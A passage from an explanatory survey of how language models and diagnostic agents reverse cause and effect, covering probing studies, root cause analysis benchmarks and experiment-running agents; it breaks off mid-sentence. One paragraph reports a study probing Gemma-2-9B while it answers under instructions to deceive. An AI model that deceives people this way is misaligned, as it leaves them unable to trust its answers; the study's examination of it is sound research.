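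Adding more interventional data to the training made the models respond more strongly when asked about an intervention, but the observations in the prompt still determined the sign of the response. In the plant, such a model would predict that servicing a pump makes it more likely to fail, and more training on interventions would strengthen that prediction. When Xun erased the observations from the prompt, the models could immediately answer from the interventional evidence. The paper's title uses "causal direction" to mean the sign of an effect, so these are sign errors rather than reversals of cause and effect.

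This differs from the erosion result, since GPT-4o followed its training over the text, while Xun's models followed the prompt over their training. GPT-4o was answering about everyday things it had already learned about, whereas Xun's models had only artificial worlds to learn from and so presumably had no such knowledge. Neither the prompt nor the training seems to take priority as a general rule. In both studies, the remedy that worked was removing the misleading material before the final answer. More reasoning or more training with the material still in place helped much less.

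### Newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since then. Yamin and colleagues tested one later model in an appendix, GPT-5 Thinking at its high reasoning setting. It closed the gap between forward and reverse stories and did much better than the older models when stories conflicted with prior knowledge. GPT-5 Thinking is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step did not have this effect, nor did moving from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the 70-billion-parameter one.

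GPT-5 Thinking made a few mistakes on forward stories, where several older models made none. Yamin and colleagues take this as a sign of actual reasoning. The closed gap is better evidence for that than the mistakes, which are weak evidence because a model can make occasional mistakes for many reasons.

Nobody seems to have repeated the reverse stories on the models of 2026. The nearest thing is a test of time order. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) had four recent models work out how pairs of events in a narrative relate in time. On pairs where one event came before the other, all four were less accurate when the narrative mentioned the later event first:

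| Model | Earlier event told first | Later event told first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen | 25.7% | 17.5% |

For DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, about three quarters of the wrong answers on the second kind of pair followed the order of telling, compared with 47% for Qwen.

This looks like the order shortcut again, but a regression that controlled for the distance between sentences and for the correct answer found no significant effect of telling order in any of the four models. The paper explains that the regression couldn't have detected one, because the models also worked from a list of events, and the correct answer was "after" exactly when the list put the later event first. Controlling for the correct answer therefore also removed the effect of the list's order.

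The paper therefore tested the order of the list and the order of the story separately. Gemini did badly whenever the list contradicted the real order, regardless of the order in the story. The other strong models did worse when the list and the story both put the later event first, as happens with a flashback. So when an engineer gives an agent a list of events to sort out, the order of the list may mislead it.

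The test is about time, not causes, but a mistake about time can lead a model to reverse cause and effect. Joshi and colleagues found a tendency to treat the earlier event as the cause. A model with that tendency will reverse a real link if it also places the alarm before the fault. And people who report a problem tend to mention the alarm first, because they noticed it first.

Models have access to the order in which they read things. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) traced this in two Llama 3 models to a single attention head, one of the many small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The head stores a simple code for position while the model reads and retrieves it when the model is asked which of two passages came first. Strengthening or removing the code changed the models' accuracy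 substantially. Shuffling blocks of sentences made little difference, so the models were not relying mainly on the logic of the story. The study did not test causal questions, so it leaves open whether the same code affects causal answers.

Reasoning models still make other kinds of causal mistakes. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested six leading models on 1,360 scenarios designed as causal traps and reports a 3.7% failure rate for GPT-5.2. The scenarios don't specifically test order or direction, so this figure doesn't measure how often models reverse cause and effect. The paper also found that the more advanced models were harder to correct with general advice. Feedback on the specific causal mistake corrected 53–59% of the persistent errors, including some that feedback on the outcome alone had failed to correct.

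## Whether a wrong answer shows that the model lacks the right one

GPT-4o often answered questions about reverse-order stories wrongly, yet it could write out the causal chain from the same stories. So a wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model can't work out the right one. Some researchers look inside models to find out whether a model failed to work out the right answer or worked it out but didn't give it.

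For each word or piece of a word in a prompt, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. The numbers are called activations. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list. At the end of the prompt, the model converts the last layer's list into a probability for every possible next word, including "Yes" and "No".

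A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to these activations. A researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the activations, and, without changing the model, finds a weight for each number in them so that the weighted sum is high when the right answer is "yes" and low when it is "no". The researcher then applies the probe to new questions. If the probe is right where the model's answer is wrong, the activations contained information that correlates with the right answer.

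A probe may pick up on something trivial. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model's program will work, but reports that prompt length alone also predicts this better than chance.

### A probe that beats the spoken answer

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) argue that models often represent the right causal answer internally but don't output it. They tested this on 80 questions whose prompts give evidence that contradicts common sense. Their example is a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The questions came from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions about small invented worlds. They fitted a probe on CLadder questions that agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to the 80 that contradict it.

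The tests covered seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and one 7-billion-parameter model each from Mistral and DeepSeek. The probe was at least 96.9% accurate on every model. The models' own "Yes" or "No" answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time, and the larger models did little better than the smaller ones.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any set of labels, so Ding and Zhang also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. Those probes averaged 64% to 69%, about 30 to 36 points below the real probes. A control of the same shape that used random directions in the hidden state scored 55% to 66%.

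The spoken answers are harder to interpret than Ding and Zhang suggest. They say that the models revert to common sense, but common sense should give the wrong answer to nearly all of these questions, and the models scored close to 50%. Two of them, DeepSeek and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, seem to say "Yes" regardless of the question. Both answered "Yes" to all 80 questions and scored 47.5% because "Yes" was correct for 38.

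### What the probe may have picked up

The paper describes its paired prompts in two ways. In one, the second question changes a few words to flip the answer, for example by replacing "cause" with "prevent". In the other, the second question swaps the cause and the effect. A probe trained on the "cause" and "prevent" pairs could succeed by tracking the sign of the influence, or just whether the answer is yes or no. We would learn nothing about causal direction from such a probe, because smoking is the cause in both versions of the question.

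The probe's data contained 80 forward questions and 80 reversed ones, so the second description seems to fit the main result. But then the probe might only detect that a question has been reversed. If a story mentions the cause first, the reversed question names the two things in the opposite order, and a probe could use that mismatch without any information about which one influences the other. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their direction label is "partly confounded with question format".

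The shuffled labels do not rule this out, because each question and its reversal received the same random label. A probe that detected only whether a question was reversed would do very well on the real labels and score near chance on the shuffled ones, so it would pass the control.

The questions also rarely ask the model to choose between a causal claim and its reverse. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), CLadder's anti-commonsense questions replace one variable with an unrelated one, producing claims such as "ear shape affects lung tar deposits". *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2024) quotes one in which drinking coffee leads to a high salary. A wrong answer to such a question usually denies a causal link or gets its sign wrong, as with the exceptions in Yamin and colleagues' stories. Some answers may be wrong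 only according to the answer key, because *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) reports that some CLadder questions lack the information needed to answer them.

Because of the format problem, Ding and Zhang base their claim on a stricter test, with 24 items of each of six kinds, that separates direct causes from shared causes and mere correlation. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was right every time, but so was the model, which said "Yes" to all 48 items with a direct cause and "No" to the other 96. The gap between probe and answer therefore appears only where the controls are weak. None of the six kinds swaps cause and effect, so this is a test for spurious links.

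In one variation, Ding and Zhang left two kinds of item out of the probe's training. The probe's accuracy on one kind fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered every item correctly. When the probe was trained on one of five wordings of the main questions and tested on the others, its accuracy averaged 67.2% and was sometimes no better than chance. A probe that detected a general representation of causal direction should depend much less on wording.

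### Whether the model uses the signal

Even a probe that finds the right answer might be using information that plays no part in the model's own answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of features while the model judged statements true or false under instructions to deceive. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to a truth probe were also among those that most affected the model's output. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

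Ding and Zhang ran three experiments of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, they took 30 commonsense questions with their reversals and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differed within each pair. They then erased the main direction along which the hidden states of such pairs differ, and the difference in output shrank by 96.3%. Erasing a direction taken from nonsense questions shrank it by 31.7%, and erasing a random one had almost no effect.

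So the direction does affect the output. But Ding and Zhang chose it because it separates a question from its reversal, and they erased it in the model's last layer. We should therefore expect the outputs for the two questions to become alike whether the direction encodes causation or just word order.

The second experiment pushed the hidden state along the same direction toward values typical of commonsense questions. Accuracy on the 80 questions changed by at most 2.5 points. The sample was too small to detect a change smaller than about ten points, so a modest effect remains possible.

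In the third, Ding and Zhang took 42 questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole last-layer state with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, or 57.1%. States from randomly chosen questions corrected 31.0%.

The transplant experiment can't show what the model had worked out about the question it got wrong. After the last layer, the model only has to convert the transplanted state into a word, so it gives the answer to the question that state came from. With two possible answers, that answer will often be right by luck.

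Copying states between two versions of the same question is more informative. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) replaced the names in CLadder questions with placeholders such as X₁, which often changes a model's answer, and trained models on both versions until the difference disappeared. Copying states between versions could then transfer the answer in two Qwen models and one Llama model. Yu concludes that the models still had the relevant information when given placeholders but misread it. Phi-3 and Gemma showed some of the signs that would count against this explanation, and the training itself may have changed what the models could do.

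Researchers may find a signal without being able to use it to correct the model. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B screen 400 patient cases, and it caught 65 of the 144 dangerous ones. A probe, however, ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The best attempt to steer the model with this kind of information corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

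The 98.2% may also overstate how well the model distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones. A physician wrote 132 of the dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. By my calculation, a probe that detected only where a case came from would reach about 83%.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks the right answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments in which three decoding methods failed to find the answer in vectors taken from a model, yet those vectors changed the model's answers.

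### Asking in another format

Ding and Zhang also tested the model without a probe, by changing how it had to answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% on plain questions of the form "Did c cause e?", 71.3% when it had to write the correct arrow, and 98.8% when it chose between c → e and e → c as options A and B.

The correct arrow was always option A, which could have helped the model. Position can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored below 40% when option A was "Yes, c causes e" and was also always correct. Still, swapping the options would have been an easy way to check for an effect of position.

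Asking a model to choose between two arrows also presupposes that a link exists. A model that rejects any link between ear shape and tar will say "No" to the plain question and may still pick the right arrow when "neither" isn't an option. The two answers then respond to different questions, so the second doesn't reveal knowledge the model couldn't express in the first.

Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the share of "Yes" answers on a similar question from 11.3% to 78.7%. Since "Yes" was always correct in that test, the model may have learned from the examples when to say "Yes" without getting better at causal reasoning. Ding and Zhang attribute the gain instead to a general rule that the examples supplied.

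### The same evidence for two causal questions

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, make shortcuts harder by changing the causal question while keeping the wording of the evidence the same. In one pair, a study tried to estimate how smart meters affect electricity use by sending households letters urging them to install one. This method works only if the letters affect electricity use solely through the meters. But the letters also contained energy-saving tips, and the letters cut use by 4.6% in homes that could not install a meter.

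One prompt is about the assumption that the tips had no effect of their own. The evidence counts against that assumption, so the correct label is "Challenges". The other prompt is about whether the letters changed electricity use by putting pressure on landlords to renovate. The correct label there is "Wrong Target", because the same evidence has no bearing on that question. The remaining options are "Favors" and "Unresolved". A pair scores only if both labels are right, so a classifier that gives both prompts the same label because the evidence sounds unfavorable gets no credit.

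The test has 49 pairs covering nine kinds of check on a study's method. Two human reviewers, who had not seen the answers, agreed on 95 of the 98 prompts. Kong and Li trained their probes on 144 separate prompts, with these results:

| Source of the label | Pairs right, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-7B | 21 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 21 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 18 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-7B, evidence left out | 0 |
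| Qwen2.5-7B's highest-scoring option | 4 |
| Classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B's four option scores | 8 |
| Best classifier using only the text | 4 |

Random guessing among four labels would get about three pairs right. The probes' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on the three labels that occur in the test, was 65.4% to 65.9%. The Qwen2.5 probe still recovered 21 pairs when it was trained without examples of the kind of check being tested, so it was not just matching familiar cases.

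This is better evidence than the CLadder result that a hidden state can contain more than the answer reveals. The result is also more modest, since even the best probes in the table missed 28 of the 49 pairs. Part of the gap between the probes and the model's answers seems to come from how the model turns its scores for the four options into a letter, because a classifier trained on those scores raised the number of correct pairs from four to eight. Kong and Li claim only that the label is recoverable from the hidden state and leave open whether the model uses it. Their labels also concern which claim the evidence bears on, so a correct label doesn't show that the model has the direction of causation right.

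### What an evaluator can conclude

Suppose a log shows that a pump fault set off an alarm, and a model answers "No" to "Did the fault cause the alarm?" An evaluator can conclude that the model fails on this question in this format. If the product uses that format, the failure is just as serious even if the model's hidden state contains the right answer, because the user sees only the model's reply and acts on it.

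As in the fundraiser story, a "No" alone doesn't show that the model has reversed cause and effect, because it may only reflect a habit of saying "No". A correct "Yes" may also reflect only a habit, given the two models that said "Yes" to everything. A confident answer isn't conclusive either. In one yes-or-no test, Qwen2.5-14B put over 97% of the probability on one word for 72.5% of the questions, yet answered only 45.0% correctly.

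Excusing the answer by claiming that the model had the right one would be just as wrong. That claim would need evidence that the hidden state distinguishes the two arrows across different wordings, and that the model uses this information when it answers. Ding and Zhang's experiments establish neither. Most evaluators would find it more useful to ask about the reverse direction as well, and to offer both arrows and "no link" in varying order. If the model then consistently picks fault → alarm, the original "No" was a poor measure of what it can do. These questions also work on closed models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

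The size of the gap in current agents is unknown. Both studies used fairly small open models, mostly from 2024, and took their main measurements before the model generated any text. An agent that reasons at length before answering has many more chances to use what it has worked out in its answer, but also more chances to reject it.

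## How agents reverse causes when they diagnose failures

A large website usually runs as dozens of separate programs, called services, that send each other requests over a network. When one service fails, the services that depend on it start failing too, and monitoring software raises alerts about all of them. Root cause analysis means working back from the alerts to the fault that started the failures. It seems well suited to an agent because it requires reading many records quickly, often at night. But an agent can easily reverse cause and effect here, because the service with the most alarming messages may not be the one where the fault began.

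An investigator works from three kinds of records. Logs are lines of text that programs write about what they are doing. Metrics are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as memory use. Request traces follow a single request from service to service, and are different from the trace of an agent's reasoning.

### A timeout in the checkout service

Suppose a shop's website calls a checkout service, and the checkout service calls a database of orders. Early one morning, the following happens:

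| Time | Event | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | After an update, the database starts leaking memory. Its memory use climbs from 50% by two points a minute. | None |
| 2:15 | Memory use reaches 80%. The database starts using the disk instead, and a reply takes 8 seconds instead of a fraction of one. | None |
| 2:16 | The checkout service waits 5 seconds, gives up, tries again and returns an error to the website. | Checkout: "timed out waiting for orders database". Website: "checkout unavailable". |
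| 2:19 | Memory use has passed 86%. | Database: "memory high" |

The trouble spread from the database to the checkout service and then to the website. An agent that has only the alerts sees a website alert about checkout, a checkout log full of errors and, three minutes later, a database short of memory. It reverses cause and effect, reporting that the checkout service failed and that its repeated requests filled up the database's memory. Repeated requests do put extra load on a database, but the leak would have continued even if nobody had tried to buy anything.

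The agent recommends restarting the checkout service and running eight copies of it instead of four. The engineer on duty does this at 2:20, and for a minute things look better, because the restarted copies have no requests waiting. But each copy keeps 50 connections open to the database, and every connection takes memory. Going from 200 connections to 400 uses up the remaining memory, and the database crashes. Customers, who already couldn't pay, now can't look up old orders or ask for refunds either, because those services use the same database. Undoing the update would have solved the problem.

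The log line was accurate and included the database's name, but the agent mistook the service that wrote the line for the source of the trouble.

An agent can also reverse cause and effect by misreading a map of the system. Engineers usually draw an arrow from the service that makes a request to the one that answers it, so the map shows checkout → database. But when the database is slow to reply, it delays checkout. An agent that reads the arrows as causal will conclude that trouble in the checkout service spread to the database. Reversing every arrow isn't safe either, because a service that sends too many requests can overload the one it calls.

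### 48,000 simulated diagnoses

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models reason about failures like this one. Many diagnostic systems combine several agents that write code, search for anomalies and pass results to each other, so a wrong diagnosis might come from a bug in the code instead of bad reasoning. The researchers removed as much of this complexity as they could. They mapped each system by hand and used ordinary software to find the anomalies and turn them into short alerts. The agents' tools could only look up components, their alerts and the connections between them. Every case had exactly one fault.

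The faults came from two public datasets. The easier one has 152 faults of 5 types in a system with 24 components. The harder one has 148 faults of 15 types in a system with 60 components, and its faults can be in machines as well as services. The six models were open models from the Llama, Qwen, Command R and DeepSeek families, with 3 to 104 billion parameters. The researchers chose open models because companies often want to keep such data in-house.

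The study compared three ways of working. In the single-pass baseline, the model got all the alerts and the whole map at once and answered without tools. In ReAct, the agent alternated between reasoning and calling a tool. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan and revised it while carrying it out. DeepSeek-R1 could not call tools, so it was tested only in the baseline. The 48,000 runs work out at ten for each combination of fault, model and way of working. The ten runs used different formats for the alerts and the map, and some left out one kind of alert.

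Each run had to end with three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component, a type of fault and the path by which the fault spread. The table shows how often the right answer was among the three. The best results in different rows may come from different models.

| | Easier dataset, best result | By chance | Harder dataset, best result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right component | 52% | 30% | 33% | 5% |
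| Right type of fault | 73% | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| Both in one hypothesis | 36% | 6% | 9% | 0.4% |

These best results are all above chance, but many combinations of model and method did worse than random guessing at naming the type of fault, and some of the smaller models also did worse than chance at naming the component. An engineer who relied on even the best model would usually get the wrong answer, although the model had three guesses and the anomalies had already been found. Using tools made little difference to the stronger models' results and worsened those of the smaller ones. The best result on the easier dataset (36%) came from the single-pass baseline, and the best on the harder one (9%) came from ReAct.

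Tools helped the models name valid paths. Under Plan-and-Execute, Llama 3.3 gave at least one valid path in 78% of runs on the easier dataset, but it had the right component and type in only 29%. A path counted as valid if every step existed on the map, so the score doesn't show whether the fault spread along that path or whether the model had the causal direction right.

### The two failures nearest to reversal

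Riddell and colleagues studied 170 runs to find out what went wrong in the reasoning, and listed 16 kinds of failure. They then used GPT-5 as a judge to label 3,073 runs. Two of the 16 kinds come close to a causal reversal.

Confused provenance means treating the component that observed a symptom as the source of the problem. In the example given to the judge, a web service logs an error in a service it depends on, and the model concludes that the web service is the root cause. The agent made this mistake about the checkout service.

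Temporal misordering means naming a later event as the cause of an earlier one. In one example, memory and disk trouble begins at 12:15, a database starts a background save at 12:20, and the model blames the save for the trouble.

This is how often the judge found each failure, with unsupported causal links for comparison. A run counts as having a failure if any of its three hypotheses has it.

| Failure | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
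|---|---|---|---|
| Confused provenance | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Temporal misordering | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Unsupported causal link | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |

The first two rows may include errors that aren't reversals, so neither gives a reversal rate. Confused provenance is a reversal when the true source also raised an alert. All the alerts in a case came from one fault, and this was in the prompt, so a diagnosis that blamed the checkout service also implied that the service had caused the database's trouble. If the database raised no alert, the model may have overlooked the database. The late background save is also ambiguous. The model reversed cause and effect if the memory trouble triggered the save, but it invented a link between unrelated events if the save was scheduled.

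In these runs, unsupported causal links were far more common than either of the possible reversals. A team that checks only the direction of an agent's causal claims would miss most of the faulty ones.

The lower figures for Plan-and-Execute don't show that planning helps. For the two smallest models, 87.3% and 77.3% of Plan-and-Execute runs ended in an execution error, and a run that stops before giving any hypotheses can't misorder them. Overall accuracy doesn't indicate how often a model makes this error either. The judge found temporal misordering more often in the Qwen models, even though the larger Qwen model had the best overall accuracy.

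### Why blaming the observer can go with a right answer

Runs with confused provenance were more likely to contain the right answer than runs without it. This probably results from the scoring, so it isn't good evidence that mistaking a symptom for a cause helps with diagnosis.

A run counted as right if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as having confused provenance if any of them blamed an observer. Since each case had one fault, at most one of three different hypotheses could be fully correct. A model that confidently blamed the database still had to name two other causes, and the checkout service and the website were the obvious choices. Its run would then count as both right and confused. Riddell and colleagues give this explanation and add that models often seemed to struggle to come up with a second and third hypothesis.

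Scoring the first hypothesis separately would remove most of the problem. The instructions required the judge to list which failures affected the first hypothesis, but the published comparison between failures and accuracy uses whole runs. To measure how often an agent would send an engineer to the wrong service, an evaluator should count reversals only in the first hypothesis, or let the agent stop after one hypothesis when it has no others.

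Other failures were associated with wrong answers. These included settling on one suspect too early, repeating the same steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and ignoring later evidence against an earlier claim. Runs with any one of these failures were at least 45% less likely to be right, though this may be partly because hard cases cause both the failures and the wrong answers. Even so, these failures would make an agent less likely to correct a reversal. The agent in the shop could have corrected itself by checking when the database's memory use started to rise, but an agent that has already settled on the checkout service has no reason to check.

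Leaving out the alerts based on request traces often made the diagnoses more accurate. Models given these alerts focused on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service ran on. The alerts were also numerous and noisy, so rarer, more useful ones were easy to miss.

### What timestamps can catch

A cause comes before its effect, so checking the order of events can catch some reversals. Riddell and colleagues recommend automatic checks of time order before anyone ranks or selects a hypothesis. Such a check would catch the claim about the background save, but it would have missed the reversal in the shop, where the effect triggered an alert before the cause did.

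The reason is how monitoring software detects unusual measurements. For metrics, the researchers used the common three-sigma rule, which raises an alert when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average. The standard deviation measures how much something normally varies, so a normally steady measurement raises an alert after a smaller change than one that varies a lot.

The shop's database runs reports and backups at all hours, so its memory use varies widely, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Memory use has to exceed 50 + 3 × 12 = 86% to raise an alert. On average, only 0.1% of checkout requests time out, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so the timeout alert comes at 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.4%. The leak started at 2:00 and caused the timeouts at 2:16, but the database's memory alert came only at 2:19.

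In this case, a check of alert times would accept the wrong diagnosis, that the checkout service caused the database's trouble, and reject the correct one, because the checkout alert came first. A judge that applied the definition of temporal misordering literally would also mark the correct diagnosis as an error, so some of the cases in the table above may be correct diagnoses.

It would be better to compare the times when the measurements started to change. The database's memory had been climbing for 16 minutes before the first timeout, and ordinary variation would hide only the first few minutes of that climb. An agent that receives only alerts can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the raw measurements. It is safer for that agent to treat alert times as a reason to re-examine a hypothesis than as a reason to reject it.

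Even correct event times rule out only some causal directions. An earlier event did not necessarily cause a later one, but Joshi and colleagues found that models tend to assume it did. In Riddell and colleagues' study, showing the alerts in time order instead of grouping them by component made no consistent difference.

### One small experiment

The engineer in the shop could have tested the diagnosis before acting on it. Four copies of the checkout service were running. Restarting just one of them would have distinguished the two explanations. If the fault was in the checkout service, the restarted copy should work while the other three kept failing. If the fault was in the database, the restarted copy would time out like the rest. (If all four copies shared a bug that came back on restart, this test would mislead, so it would help to send a simple query straight to the database as well.)

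As with the pump fault and its alarm, the records fit both causal directions, and an intervention can show which is right. An agent that can run experiments should be able to correct some of its own reversals. In practice, how well current agents do this depends a lot on whether they run the experiment or only imagine it.

### Questions about imagined interventions

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that training alone cannot teach a model to choose between causal graphs that produce similar data. They model a language model as a scorer that gives similar scores to similar inputs. Let y⁺ be the right answer to a question x and y⁻ a wrong one, and let δ measure how different the two look to the model. They prove that

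score(x, y⁺) − score(x, y⁻) ≤ Bκ√(2δ),

where B limits how large the model's weights can get and κ limits the size of its internal features. As the two answers become more alike, δ approaches zero, and so does the largest possible difference in score. Descriptions of two similar graphs with 24 variables can share over 99% of their text, so on this account a model would hardly be able to prefer the right one.

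The inequality follows from the assumptions, but it applies only to models that stay close to their starting point during training and don't develop new internal features. Roy and Parbhoo present it as the proof behind Wu and colleagues' claim that language models should not decide causal questions. The proof has a similar weakness, because it shows that one simplified kind of learning fails but doesn't establish whether a model that reasons at length learns or answers in that way.

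Their alternative takes the final decision away from the language model. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. The model proposes possible causal graphs, such as database → checkout and checkout → database. Each starts with the same probability.
2. Ordinary software picks the question whose answer would best separate the graphs. Here it might be "If someone restarts the checkout service, does the database's memory use change?"
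3. The model answers yes or no several times, and the majority counts.
4. The software raises the probability of the graphs that predicted this answer and lowers the others. If it assumes that the model is right 80% of the time, a "no" raises database → checkout from 50% to 80%, and a second "no" on another such question raises it to 94%.
5. The loop continues until one graph is probable enough or the rounds run out.

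The same language model that proposed the graphs also answers the questions about interventions, and nobody restarts anything to check, so the answers contain no new information about the system. If the model wrongly identifies the checkout service as what is filling up the database, it will answer "yes" both times, and the software will assign a 94% probability to the reversed graph. Asking several times doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

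Roy and Parbhoo's guarantee that their procedure finds the right graph quickly can't be correct as stated. They assume that the model answers correctly more than half the time and that, for each wrong graph, some intervention would distinguish it from the right one. With n graphs and an error rate of η, they claim that T rounds are enough, where T is log n / log((1 − η)/η) rounded up to a whole number, and that the chance of success is at least 1 − nη^T. For 16 graphs and an error rate of 1%, this gives one round and at least an 84% chance of success, but a single yes-or-no answer can't pick out one graph from 16. The proof treats every answer as evidence against every wrong graph, when an answer is evidence only against the graphs that predicted the opposite.

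They tested the procedure on Corr2Cause, a benchmark where the model is given a list of correlated variables and must decide whether a causal claim follows. They report that it matched fine-tuned models without any training. They also built a larger version with 18,000 questions about 7 to 24 variables, on which it beat two kinds of trained model by an average of 24%. But the correct answer to all 18,000 questions is "no", so a program that always answers "no" would get a perfect score. The 24% lead is therefore weak evidence that the procedure finds the right causal direction.

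### Agents that run experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that get results back from simulated systems. These include greenhouses, data centers and hospital wards, all with output that has dropped. Each system has about 25 controls and 26 signals that the agent can measure. Some controls act on the hidden cause, some relieve the symptom without affecting the cause, some do harm and some do nothing. The researchers assigned these roles at random, so an agent can't rely on what it already knows about greenhouses.

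The agent gets 15 experiments. In each one, it either measures 400 units as they are or sets some controls and sees what happens to 400 new units. It can also run code on the results. At the end, it recommends a repair and explains the cause. The simulator then applies the repair and compares the improvement with that of the best repair the researchers' search could find:

benefit = (result with the agent's repair − result with no repair) / (result with the best repair − result with no repair)

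The repair passes if the benefit is at least 0.9. For example, if output is 60 without a repair and 100 with the best one, the agent has to reach 96. The explanation gets a separate score for whether the agent identifies the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlates and the sign of each useful control's effect. A case is accepted only if both the repair and the explanation pass.

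Chen and colleagues tested 12 models, including some of the strongest of 2026, on 54 cases. GPT-6 Astra had 43% of cases accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Since the simulator recorded every experiment, the researchers could see how far each investigation got. These are some of their figures, from each model's first run:

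| Model | Tested a useful control on its own | Also moved it the right way | Ran a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
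| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered, but often missed the right setting or a second control that the repair also needed. Most of the open-weight models tested a useful control on its own in fewer than half of their cases. When an agent ran a working repair, it then recommended it 95% of the time, so agents rarely failed because they didn't act on good evidence.

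The agents ran experiments, but only 55% of their working repairs came with a correct explanation. An agent that tries enough repairs can find one that works and still be wrong about why, so a working repair is weak evidence for the causal claims in the agent's report.

The benchmark doesn't directly measure how often agents reverse cause and effect. Its "confounded reversal" cases test for sign errors instead. The records make a useful control look harmful, and the agent has to discover that it should turn the control the opposite way from what the records suggest. GPT-6 Astra repaired 56% of these cases, and the other two leading models repaired just under 40%.

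Another group of cases comes closer to reversal. In these cases, one control changes the reported output but not the real output, so using it is like disconnecting an alarm to fix the fault. An agent that recommends this control is treating the report as a cause of what it reports. The three leading models repaired 72% to 78% of these cases, so at most 28% of attempts failed because the agent mistook the reading for the cause. The true share may be lower, since some attempts may have failed for other reasons, such as a wrong setting. This is encouraging, but the results for the GPT-6 models come from three runs of six cases each.

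No model repaired more than 6% of the cases with two independent causes, or of the cases in which a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. This matters for diagnosis because real incidents can have several faults, while each case in Riddell and colleagues' study had only one.

Several results suggest that experiments help. Raising the limit from 15 to 30 experiments increased Claude Opus 5.5's share of accepted cases by 13 points. Lowering it to 8 reduced the model's share of working repairs by a similar amount, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.07). A simple program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. It repaired just over half the cases, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra, but explained causes poorly. Since it did no causal reasoning in words, most of its success at repairs must have come from testing.

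The second part of the benchmark gives the agent a specific causal question and lets it request data. Claude Opus 5.5 got 49% of the main questions right by guessing and 83% to 94% with data. This gain isn't all due to experiments, because the guesses were on a larger set of questions and the data also included plain observations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models at answering the questions it was given, although it had repaired almost nothing when it had to work out what to ask.

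Agents also lost track of their own evidence. In the standard setup, an agent saw only its latest result and notes. Showing GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its share of accepted cases from 41% to 56%. Some single runs also differed widely, with GPT-6.1 Sol having 43%, 22% and 31% of the same cases accepted in three runs.

An experiment in the simulator uses up one of the 15 allowed and harms nobody. In the live shop, restarting the checkout service interrupts customers who are paying, and the wrong experiment can crash the database. An agent on a live system needs small, reversible experiments, such as restarting one copy of a service out of four, and somebody has to decide which ones it may run without asking permission.

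### Finding the error that mattered in an agent's log

The failing system may itself be a team of agents. For example, one agent searches, another writes code, a third checks the result, and the final answer is wrong. As with the checkout service, the failure shows up in the agent that delivers the answer but may have started much earlier.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decisive error in the log of such a team. This is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success or, if no single correction would have done that, the step whose correction would have helped the most. The first error isn't always decisive. When a search misses some information, a later agent may notice and search again. But if an agent makes up the missing information, the other agents have trouble detecting it, and making it up is the decisive error.

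Their method has a language model do the following:

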